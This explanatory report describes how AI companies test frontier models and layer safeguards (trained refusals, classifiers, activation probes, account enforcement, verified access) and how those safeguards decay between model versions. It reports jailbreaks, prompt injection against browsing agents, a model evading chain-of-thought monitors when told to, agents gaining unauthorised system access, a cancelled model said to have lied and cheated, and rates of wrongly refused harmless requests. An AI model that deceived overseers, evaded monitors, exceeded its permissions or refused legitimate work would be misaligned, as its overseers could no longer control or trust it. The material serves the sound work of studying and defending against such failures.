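# How AI companies build safeguards and decide on releases as frontier models succeed one another

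## From a trained model to a public release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 series were frontier models. Such models write software, operate computers and carry out long office tasks, and the strongest can find security flaws that nobody had noticed. The company that trains a frontier model decides whether to release it, when, and to whom. Before deciding, its staff test the model for dangerous abilities and add safeguards to limit harm. In 2026, they often had to repeat this work for the next model within weeks.

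A safeguard is any measure that makes harmful use or harmful behaviour of a model less likely or less damaging. Harmful use means that a person uses the model for a bad purpose, such as a cyberattack. Harmful behaviour means that the model itself takes a harmful action, such as breaking into a computer without permission while working on an innocent task. A model's safety system consists of all its safeguards and the staff, data and tools that keep them running.

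Some safeguards are content controls, which act on a model's inputs or outputs, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a biological weapon. Others are capability controls, which limit what the model can do or who can use a particular ability. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it blocked most users from creating exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) and planned to open such work later to trusted members of its Daybreak programme, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A filter has to assess each exchange, and in security work a defender's request and an attacker's can be identical. Restricting access avoids the need for that assessment, but it also shuts out honest people whom the company has not vetted.

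A safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it must do before release. It may set capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. The evaluator METR compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine. These thresholds most often cover biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

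OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two such levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model to be ready before release, and those for a Critical model to be ready during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

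The public learns about most of this from the system card, the document a company publishes with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. (Some companies call it a model card.)

### The order of a launch

GPT-6 Astra is a useful launch to follow because OpenAI described its preparations on 1 September 2026 and released the model with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later.

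Training starts with a long stage on text and other data. Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts tasks and a grading process rewards the better attempts. Some of the safety work happens during training, when the model learns to refuse certain requests. Engineers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training. A thief could run a stolen checkpoint, so OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints and tightened the rules on who could open them.

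Testers can check a model for dangerous abilities while it is still being trained, using checkpoints, and learn early whether it is approaching a threshold. METR found that companies' policies typically schedule tests during training as well as before and after release. Early warning gave OpenAI time to respond to Astra. The company first judged that the model might be Critical, then gathered more evidence, and over several weeks held back parts of its development and release. In one assessment, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened web browser and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer as soon as the browser opened a file. After results like that, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed the Critical threshold.

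Meanwhile, other staff add the safeguards. OpenAI uses several layers against cyber misuse: refusals the model learned in training, classifiers that check its inputs and outputs, and slower detection work that looks for abuse afterwards. Red teams, which are people or programs acting as attackers, then try to get past these layers. One method is the jailbreak, a prompt written to trick a model into answering a request it would otherwise refuse. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates cover only the model's own refusals, so they do not show how often an attacker would get past all the layers.

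A company's own staff usually get to use a model before the public does. This internal deployment carries its own risks for a model like Astra, as OpenAI had learned from what it calls the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents taking a cyber test compromised a third party's systems. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused certain frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. According to the card, OpenAI then required alignment evaluations before internal use, to test whether the model keeps to its instructions and permissions. Astra became widely available to staff as a coding agent only after these evaluations and a period of restricted use. Monitoring software covered every session in which the model used tools, and it paged people who could stop the work.

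In the release review that follows, the company uses the test results to decide whether to release, restrict, delay or cancel the model. OpenAI delayed Astra before releasing it, and cancelled the planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

After reviewers approve a model, the company may release it in stages, opening it to a few selected users first and widening access later. OpenAI first released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days", as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), Semafor likened this to Anthropic's earlier restricted release of its model Mythos.

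Google did much the same with Gemini 4 Argon. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reports that Google started with a very limited group of testers and meant to expand access once it judged the model robust enough. *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and a Month of AI Breakthroughs* (2026) says the early users were trusted cyber defenders, whose feedback Google was using to adjust the safeguards before a wider release. A staged release is therefore partly a final round of testing, done by real users instead of red teams.

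Monitoring continues after launch. For Astra, OpenAI extended the system it used internally to outside users. Classifiers check the model's reasoning and actions in every session that uses tools, and stop activity that looks unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may then have to review the action before the task continues, while a task run through the developer interface stops. OpenAI warned that the system would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to security, and said it would keep adjusting the system.

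### What can overlap and what has to wait

In practice, many of these steps overlap, and a company that releases a model every few weeks depends on that overlap.

A test result applies to the specific version of the model that was tested, but work that does not depend on the exact version can start early. While the model is still changing, engineers can secure the training systems, build classifiers and collect attack prompts, and testers can use checkpoints to estimate roughly how capible it will be. Testers also do not need to wait for the filters to be built. OpenAI ran its main safety benchmarks on Astra without the system-level safeguards to see the model's underlying behaviour.

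Other work has to be done on the final model with its final safeguards switched on. This includes testing how the two behave together and running regression tests, which replay old attacks to check that none of them works again. A reviewer can form a view from checkpoint results, but the final decision has to rest on evidence about the model that users will get, or on a good argument that its differences from the checkpoints do not matter.

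Late changes to a model can make earlier test results out of date. After early testers complained about GPT-6.2, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that some reviewers had missed substantial changes made in the final three to four days before launch. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*, reported this as a story about product reviews, but it also matters for safety tests. If the changes touched the model's weights, the numbers set during training, then a safety result from the week before described a slightly different model. If they touched only the software around the model, most results would still apply, though perhaps not those on how it behaves with tools. Sottiaux's reply is compatible with either.

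### The pace in the autumn of 2026

The companies' own pages confirm the main releases, though not always the day. OpenAI's system card gives a date for GPT-6 Astra, and its change log lists an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna under 22 September. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* confirms that a 6.1 model was released, and Schenck (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol with Astra-like performance on a budget*, gives the date. The stronger GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. OpenAI announced the next pair in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, and Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, gives the day.

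Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*) and opened it to everyone 13 days later (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, in a second post with the same title). *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) followed in November.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | OpenAI begins the staged release of GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| 22 September | OpenAI adds GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the Astra system card as they launch | OpenAI |
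| 29 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6.1 Sol | Schenck |
| 30 September | Google announces Gemini 4 Argon, with access for a few testers | Kavukcuoglu |
| October | OpenAI's planned month for GPT-6.1 Astra, which it cancelled in September | Gangwar |
| 13 October | Google opens Gemini 4 Argon to everyone | Kavukcuoglu |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Rojas |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon | Kavukcuoglu |

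OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra and launched several smaller models in between. Google released models more often than the table suggests. Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber came out shortly before Argon, and the company's September news also included two new voice models, according to *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Argon and a Month of AI Breakthroughs*.

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model has changed. A point release is an update a company presents as a small step from an existing model, such as a move from version 6 to 6.1. Yet OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly matching GPT-6 Astra in coding, computer use and professional work at a fifth of the price. GPT-6.2 Astra then beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost. Lower cost matters for safety even if ability doesn't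 improve, because an attacker can afford more attempts. A cheap model that catches up with an expensive one at coding may or may not have caught up at cyberattacks, so someone has to test that separately.

### Why succession is a problem of its own

Companies carry most of a model's safety system forward to the next model. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch. For GPT-5.6 it added activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals instead of its text. For Astra it kept those improvements and worked mainly on the model's own refusals and on detecting abuse spread across several conversations. It also turned old jailbreaks into regression tests. A model with a well-studied predecessor is in some ways easier to judge than one without, since testers have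 a baseline and a library of known attacks.

Safeguards and tests carried over from the previous model may not suit the new one. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score cannot show how much further a model's ability goes, and OpenAI also worried that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It had to do this while the release was already waiting on safety work.

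A safeguard can also weaken without anyone altering it. Part of OpenAI's monitoring reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol did and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This evidence comes largely from tests that asked for evasion, and on OpenAI's other tests Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Still, Astra was harder to monitor even though it behaved better overall, and a company that simply reused its old monitor would have noticed only the better behavior.

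Staff time is also a consideration, because work on successive models overlaps. On 28 August, six days before it released Astra, OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of the model, so any lessons from Astra's first weeks in public would come when its successor was already in training. The change log of the Astra card shows some of the same overlap after launch. On 22 September, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a health benchmark, which a faulty configuration had distorted, noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests, and published safety information on two further models. A week later, on the day it released GPT-6.1 Sol, it added an appendix on a new line of always-on agents that run on Astra.

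## The safeguards around a model, layer by layer

Suppose a user asks GPT-6 Astra why an experiment with a respiratory virus keeps failing. The user may be a virologist, or someone who wants to grow a dangerous virus and lacks the training. The request is dual-use, meaning the answer could help either legitimate research or an attack. OpenAI lists such help among the things it withholds from Astra's ordinary users, even where the model on its own might answer. Several safeguards apply before any reply reaches the user, and they differ considerably in what they can detect and what they cost.

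### Written policy and trained refusal

The first safeguard is written policy. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the model, and a more detailed internal policy sorts requests by danger. Experts judge how an attack would unfold, which helps define the categories that later layers apply. For biology, OpenAI worked through three scenarios at its High level, each with a different pathogen and attacker. It is developing four more for the Critical level and held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists. OpenAI expects an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, so it worries less about a single answer that slips past one layer.

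Writing a policy takes experts' time, and its categories may also exclude legitimate work. A policy fails when its categories leave out a danger, because the classifiers that engineers train on those categories aren't trained to stop it.

The next layer is the model itself, which is trained to refuse dangerous requests. It reads the whole conversation and produces an answer, a refusal, or a partial answer that leaves out the dangerous part. This adds almost nothing to the cost of running the model, which has to write some reply anyway. The main downsides are the training required and the honest requests that the model wrongly refuses. In OpenAI's biology tests, Astra responded safely to 99.8% of the most severe requests and 97.0% of dual-use requests, compared with 94.3% and 91.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless requests, twice Sol's 1.1%.

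Jailbreaks can get past a model's trained refusals. On a fixed set of jailbreaks for high-risk biology, Sol refused 5.8% of requests and Astra refused 97.3%. The gap overstates Sol's weakness in everyday use, because OpenAI built the set from attacks designed to beat earlier models. Familiarity with the attacks is unlikely to fully explain Astra's score, because half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

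### Classifiers on the way in and on the way out

A misuse classifier is a separate model that scores requests or answers for signs of harmful use. An input classifier reads the user's message, and the system blocks the message if the score passes a set threshold. An output classifier reads the answer as the main model writes it and can cut it off partway. Both use computing power on every message, and both can miss harmful content or block harmless content. An input classifier can't check what the model will write, and an output classifier that reads only the answer misses the context the question provides.

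Anthropic described an influential version in early 2025 in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted kinds of content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden kinds, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual safety training then wrote requests and answers for each category. Software varied these by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known styles of jailbreak, and another program generated new attacks. The researchers trained an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. To cover a new danger, staff can edit the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers.

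After the model produces each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. Users can therefore watch the answer appear as usual, but the company cannot take back anything they have already seen.

The researchers used HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to invite 405 people to attack a prototype for rewards of up to $15,000. Participants received ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. In an estimated 3,000-plus hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One apparent success resulted from a fault in the surrounding software, which suggests that testers should attack the whole system and not only the classifier.

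That prototype refused too many harmless requests for everyday use, so Sharma and colleagues trained a second, more practical version against chemical weapons. With this version, the model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. The 3,000 hours of human attack tested the prototype, not the second version.

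A year later, Anthropic reported that attackers had broken this design. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. It took 50% more compute to run than the older pair. To reduce the compute, they added a smaller classifier that checked all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to the exchange classifier. In the final version, they replaced the smaller classifier with an activation probe.

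### Reading the model's internal signals

An activation probe uses the numbers that the main model computes internally as it produces each token. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability of harm. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many.

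A probe that works in real time is hard to train because the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful answer may open with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would push the probe to give those high scores too. Cunningham and colleagues gave most of the training weight to the tokens the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that a single high score would not get an entire answer flagged. With both changes, the probe almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small language model, on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attacks.

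The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, though. It also works only with the model it reads, so engineers must train a new probe for each new model.

In the final Anthropic system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The researchers tested it in a "shadow deployment", a trial that runs alongside the live service, on a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic ending on 1 January 2026. It flagged 0.05% of requests. In the table below, a high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

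| System tested by Cunningham and colleagues | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

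The clearest result is the saving in cost. If the older classifiers added about 24% to the cost of running a model, as the 2025 paper reported, the new system would add less than 1%. False refusals fell more modestly, from 0.073% with the older type of system to 0.05% with the new one in Cunningham and colleagues' own comparison. The fall looks larger when they compare their 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025.

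The robustness figure rests on very few discovered vulnerabilities. Red teamers spent about 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability. At the older system's rate, they would have found three or four on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time. The improvement is therefore likely but not firmly established. No attack got the final system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Paid bounty hunters had not found such an attack on the previous two-stage system either, but experts outside the bounty programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

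For Astra's higher-risk uses, OpenAI runs the probes it introduced with GPT-5.6. When the model's internal signals suggest that a harmful passage is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check looks at the content. If the check finds harm, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise, the text resumes. An honest user who triggers a false alarm from the probes therefore has a short wait instead of a refusal.

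### OpenAI's two-stage monitor

OpenAI also runs a two-stage monitor for biology and cybersecurity on every Astra conversation. The first stage is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content concerns either subject. Anything it flags goes to a "safety reasoner", a model trained to identify which category on OpenAI's list of threats an answer belongs to. If the category is high-risk, the monitor blocks the answer. The first stage would flag the question about the respiratory virus just for being about biology, and the second would probably block the reply, because troubleshooting such an experiment is on the restricted list.

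Anthropic's first stage checks messages for attempts at misuse, while OpenAI's checks whether they concern a particular topic. A topic filter sends many students' homework questions to the second stage, which uses more compute, but it doesn't have to infer the user's intent. If the filter misses the topic, the message may never reach the reasoning model in the second stage.

OpenAI compares the reasoner to gpt-oss-safeguard, a model it has published for others to use. A model of that type reads a written policy and reasons about whether a piece of content breaks it. Staff can change the rules by rewriting the policy, whereas an ordinary classifier needs new examples and more training. The reasoning makes the model slower and more expensive per message, so it runs second. It can also misapply a vague rule.

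SecureBio, an outside group that tests models for biological risk, assessed how well the safeguards work together by running its BioTIER test on a version of Astra with safeguards. According to OpenAI's card, this version refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. The tighter safeguards therefore still let through about one in six of the requests SecureBio wanted refused, and they blocked nearly five times as many harmless ones as before. Some of the answers to requests SecureBio wanted refused may have contained little of use to an attacker, and SecureBio and OpenAI may disagree about which requests a model should refuse.

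OpenAI used the same safeguards for GPT-6 Sol and Luna as for their GPT-5.6 counterparts. November's GPT-6.2 models are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Their biology safeguards again combine trained refusals with separate classifiers.

### Why most alarms are false

Companies arrange detectors in stages partly because serious misuse is rare. Suppose 1,000 out of 1 billion messages are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 950 true flags and about 1 million false ones. Fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct, so if a company banned people based on these flags alone, almost everyone it banned would be innocent.

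A second stage can then examine only the flagged messages. If it catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly passes on 1% of the harmless ones, about 900 true flags and 10,000 false ones remain. One flag in twelve is now correct, and human reviewers could check that many. Because the second stage reads only about 1 million messages, it can use a thousand times as much compute per message as the first before their totals are equal. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on Google's models, traces this idea to object detection in images, where Viola and Jones in 2001 used a first step that needed little compute to discard most of the candidates.

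Adding the second stage also increases the number of harmful messages missed, from 50 to about 100. Companies can reduce that number by setting the first stage to flag more messages, because a flag there leads to a second look instead of a refusal. This is why Anthropic's probe escalates 5.5% of traffic while the whole system refuses only 0.05%.

The calculation assumes that a harmless message wrongly flagged by the first stage is no more likely than any other to be wrongly flagged by the second. That is optimistic, because the first stage flags a virologist's message for its resemblance to weapons work, and the same resemblance can mislead the second. If the second stage wrongly flagged 10% of these messages instead of 1%, there would be 100,000 false flags, and fewer than 1% of all flags would be correct.

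The one-in-a-million figure is also only an assumption, and harmful messages probably come in clusters. A serious attacker sends many of them, often from the same account, which gives a company another way to find the attacker.

### Accounts and longer patterns

In account-level enforcement, a company uses flags and other signals gathered over time to make a decision about a customer. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may review it automatically and, in some cases, manually. The company can add monitoring, restrict the most sensitive abilities, invite the user to apply for verified access, or suspend the account. It can also switch Astra to a stricter refusal boundary that OpenAI trained into the model for this purpose. Astra then refuses most of the dual-use security work it would normally help with.

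This layer can detect a pattern that no single message reveals, such as repeated attempts to combine security flaws into an attack. It takes reviewers' time and requires the company to keep and connect records of users' activity. It is slow, so some harm may happen before the company acts, and a banned user can try to return under another name. OpenAI calls it a coarse tool that will catch some useful defensive work. When a business builds its own product on OpenAI's models, thousands of people may share one account. OpenAI lets these businesses attach an identifier to each user's traffic so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the others.

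An agent can also do damage when its user has asked for nothing wrong, so OpenAI monitors Astra's tool-using sessions for unauthorised actions. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before the monitor reacts. Depending on how a developer connects to the model, some requests through OpenAI's developer interface contain no information linking them to one another. For those requests, the monitor can send an alert but cannot reconstruct the full session or pause it automatically.

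### Limiting the ability itself

All the layers so far judge particular messages, actions or accounts. Capability controls reduce what there is to misuse in the first place.

A company can first do this before training, by removing dangerous documents from the data. A jailbreak cannot extract knowledge that a model never acquired. But filtering also removes useful science, the company cannot easily reverse it for trusted users, and a capable model may work out the missing facts or look them up. OpenAI filters Astra's training data, with the stated aim of reducing personal information. Whatever else the company removes, its newest model retains a lot of virology knowledge that the other safeguards have to protect. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version of the model with its biology classifiers off scored about 61% on a virology test where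 the expert baseline is 21.6%.

Companies can also restrict the tools a model uses. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, describes a model that could run code in a terminal with limited network access. OpenAI treated that launch as High capability in biology and switched on the matching safeguards. Restricting a tool limits both accidents and misuse, and the company doesn't have to guess the user's intentions. But it also blocks legitimate tasks that need the connection, and it fails if the model gets around the restriction or a user copies the output and runs it elsewhere.

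Rate limits cap how many requests an account can make in a given time, which matters because attackers can keep trying. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the prompts in OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks. If each attempt had that chance of success and attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and other safeguards would stop some of them, but a low failure rate still gives limited protection without some cap on attempts. A cap also slows down heavy legitimate users, and an attacker with many accounts can get around it.

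One of Anthropic's safeguards falls between filtering content and limiting ability. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, but when Fable's classifiers detect cybersecurity work, the system sends the request to the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that, as a result, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. Users whose requests are flagged by mistake still get an answer from the weaker model, which made it easier for Anthropic to set the classifiers cautiously. SecurityBrief UK reports that Fable 5 has a wider "safety margin" than earlier models, so the classifiers may act on a harmless prompt that isn't clearly safe.

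Fable 5 was out of service for 19 days in June 2026 after a jailbreak, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026). When the model returned, Anthropic proposed a five-level scale for jailbreak severity, based partly on how much ability a jailbreak unlocks. Anthropic kept roughly the same limits on risky requests for Fable 5.1 but loosened them to allow searches for flaws in source code. Claude Sonnet 5 is much weaker at hacking, so Anthropic gave it lighter safeguards, similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

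### Verified access

Our virologist has to prove who they are to get past these restrictions. Under verified access, a company gives a person or organisation a more permissive version of the service based on evidence about them. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* sets out a plan to offer this to selected institutions, and concedes that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers.

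OpenAI now offers biologists two kinds of access. The first lets vetted organisations use the company's main models with fewer restrictions on dual-use work. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* asks applicants about their organisation and intended work. The second is access to a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI opened to selected business customers in April 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026), customers must do work that improves human health, conduct legitimate research, and have strong security and governance. Buntz's *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (2026) reports that OpenAI offered US federal agencies early access in May through a biodefence programme. OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide in September, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind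 for life sciences research* (2026), and released a newer version, GPT-Rosalind-6, in October.

The equivalent for security professionals is Trusted Access for Cyber, also called Daybreak. Organisations apply for their teams, while individuals verify their identity and must turn on stronger account protection. OpenAI measured what members gain from one tier, Daybreak Blue. On tasks that asked for a working demonstration of a security flaw, Astra completed 2.4% with ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. On authorised practice attacks, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. The tier still has firm limits. In a separate test covering many kinds of advanced cyber work, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests.

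Those numbers also show how much defenders who have not applied lose to the ordinary safeguards. Anthropic was stricter at first. In April 2026, its Project Glasswing gave the first Mythos-class model only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software, according to its launch announcement for Fable 5. The US government helped write the access programme for Mythos 5.1's biology abilities, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

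Verification takes staff time and leaves out independent researchers who have no institution to vouch for them. It fails when a criminal takes over a trusted account, or when a trusted user goes beyond the approved work. OpenAI plans for both problems and keeps monitoring members and blocking the most dangerous kinds of help.

### Do the layers share blind spots?

In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI calls its overall approach defence in depth. The case for it is that an attack has to get past every layer. If the model's own refusals missed 10% of attacks, a classifier missed 5%, and their failures were independent, only 0.5% of attacks would get past both. An attacker who needed twenty useful answers would have to get past both layers twenty times.

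The objection is that the failures are not independent. If every attack that beats the classifier also beats the model's refusals, 5% get through and the refusals add nothing. A universal jailbreak also defeats the argument about twenty answers, because once it works on one question it will probably work on the next. Some overlap is likely, because one company's layers apply the same written policy and so share its omissions. Their training data also often comes from the same source. In the Anthropic work, the probe was trained on another classifier's scores and could have inherited that classifier's mistakes.

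The best direct measurement comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who compared how different detectors ranked the same set of attacks. The probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier stopped clearly more attacks than either did alone, while combining two classifiers helped only modestly. All the detectors were trained on similar data, so the probe's advantage probably comes from reading the model's internal signals instead of its text. The paper on Gemini's probes cites a related result, in which probes defended better than language models against one family of attacks. However, these studies used collections of past attacks, and an attacker who knew about both layers would look for a new attack that beats both.

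OpenAI tries to create the same kind of difference by training Astra's biology refusals separately from its classifiers. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show why this is worth doing. SecureBio tested whether the model would help evade the checks that companies run on orders for synthetic DNA. With their classifiers off, earlier models had refused every such request, but an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. Every version with the full production safeguards blocked all the requests, so the classifiers stopped those that the model itself did not refuse. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a version that refused all of them without classifiers.

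On this evidence, layering is worthwhile when the layers use different information, such as the text, the model's internal signals and the history of an account. Adding another classifier of the same kind helps much less. The SecureBio case also shows a weakness in verified access. A company may switch off some classifiers for trusted users, and if it had done so with that early version, the only layer left would have been the one that refused 2.1% of requests.

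## Keeping safeguards working from one model to the next

SecureBio's finding about DNA orders shows that a new model can lack refusals its predecessors had. A model's refusals are part of its weights, so engineers cannot copy them into a successor as they would a filter. A newly trained model has to learn them again, and a model made by further training of an existing one can lose some of them. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) cites several studies in which fine-tuning (a short extra round of training) weakened a model's safety behaviour. Companies therefore have to repeat refusal training and measure the result for each model.

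Written policies carry over more easily because they describe what people may do with a model, which mostly stays the same. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as rigorous as they are now, with safeguards no weaker than its first Constitutional Classifiers.

Companies can also reuse old test questions on a new model, though the results may become less informative. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, it did as well as the earlier model o3 on the company's standard set of unsafe requests. OpenAI planned to stop publishing that set and move to a harder one made up of conversations with several rounds, modelled on real use. A company that changes its test in this way also needs to run the old model on the new questions to tell whether the new model is safer.

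A text classifier can check a new model's answers from the first day, but its cut-off (the score at which it flags text) may no longer suit them. Engineers use text from the old model and its users to set a cut-off that flags only a small share of harmless text. If the new model writes longer and more technical answers, harmless ones may score higher, and the classifier will interrupt more legitimate work.

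New abilities can also cause harms that the old categories leave out. A policy written for a chatbot sorts answers by their content, such as instructions for making a weapon, but an agent that operates a web browser can do damage without writing anything objectionable. In a prompt injection attack, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. In a post about Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, OpenAI warned that a successful attack could make the agent forward a private email, send money or delete files. On long tasks, an agent may also keep going after its user has told it to stop. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* mentions three incidents, reported by Anthropic in July 2026, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The training data for a classifier of weapons requests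 contains no examples of these harms, so the company has to write new categories and collect new data. It may also need a monitor that checks an agent's actions as well as its words.

### Refitting the probes

Activation probes need the most work because each one is fitted to a single model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. An old probe cannot run on a new model that produces a different number of activations. If the number is the same, the probe will run, but the activations may represent different things than they did in the old model.

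Duan measured how much this matters on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. He trained probes for four tasks, including spotting harmful requests and spotting personal information. He then kept the probes fixed, updated the models in twelve ways, and made 2,520 comparisons of the probes' accuracy before and after. He measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0.5 for one that does no better than chance.

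Fine-tuning lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, while quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, did so in only about 2%. In about one case in seven, fine-tuning left the probe with an AUC below 0.70, which Duan counted as unusable. Probes for personal information degraded most and probes for refusals least. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the models still carried the signal in a slightly different form.

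However, AUC can stay high while the probe goes wrong in practice, because AUC does not depend on the cut-off. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set the cut-off so that the probe flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with an updated public version and counted the flags again, keeping the probe and cut-off fixed. In 18 such tests, the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and all 18 probes would have met Duan's criteria.

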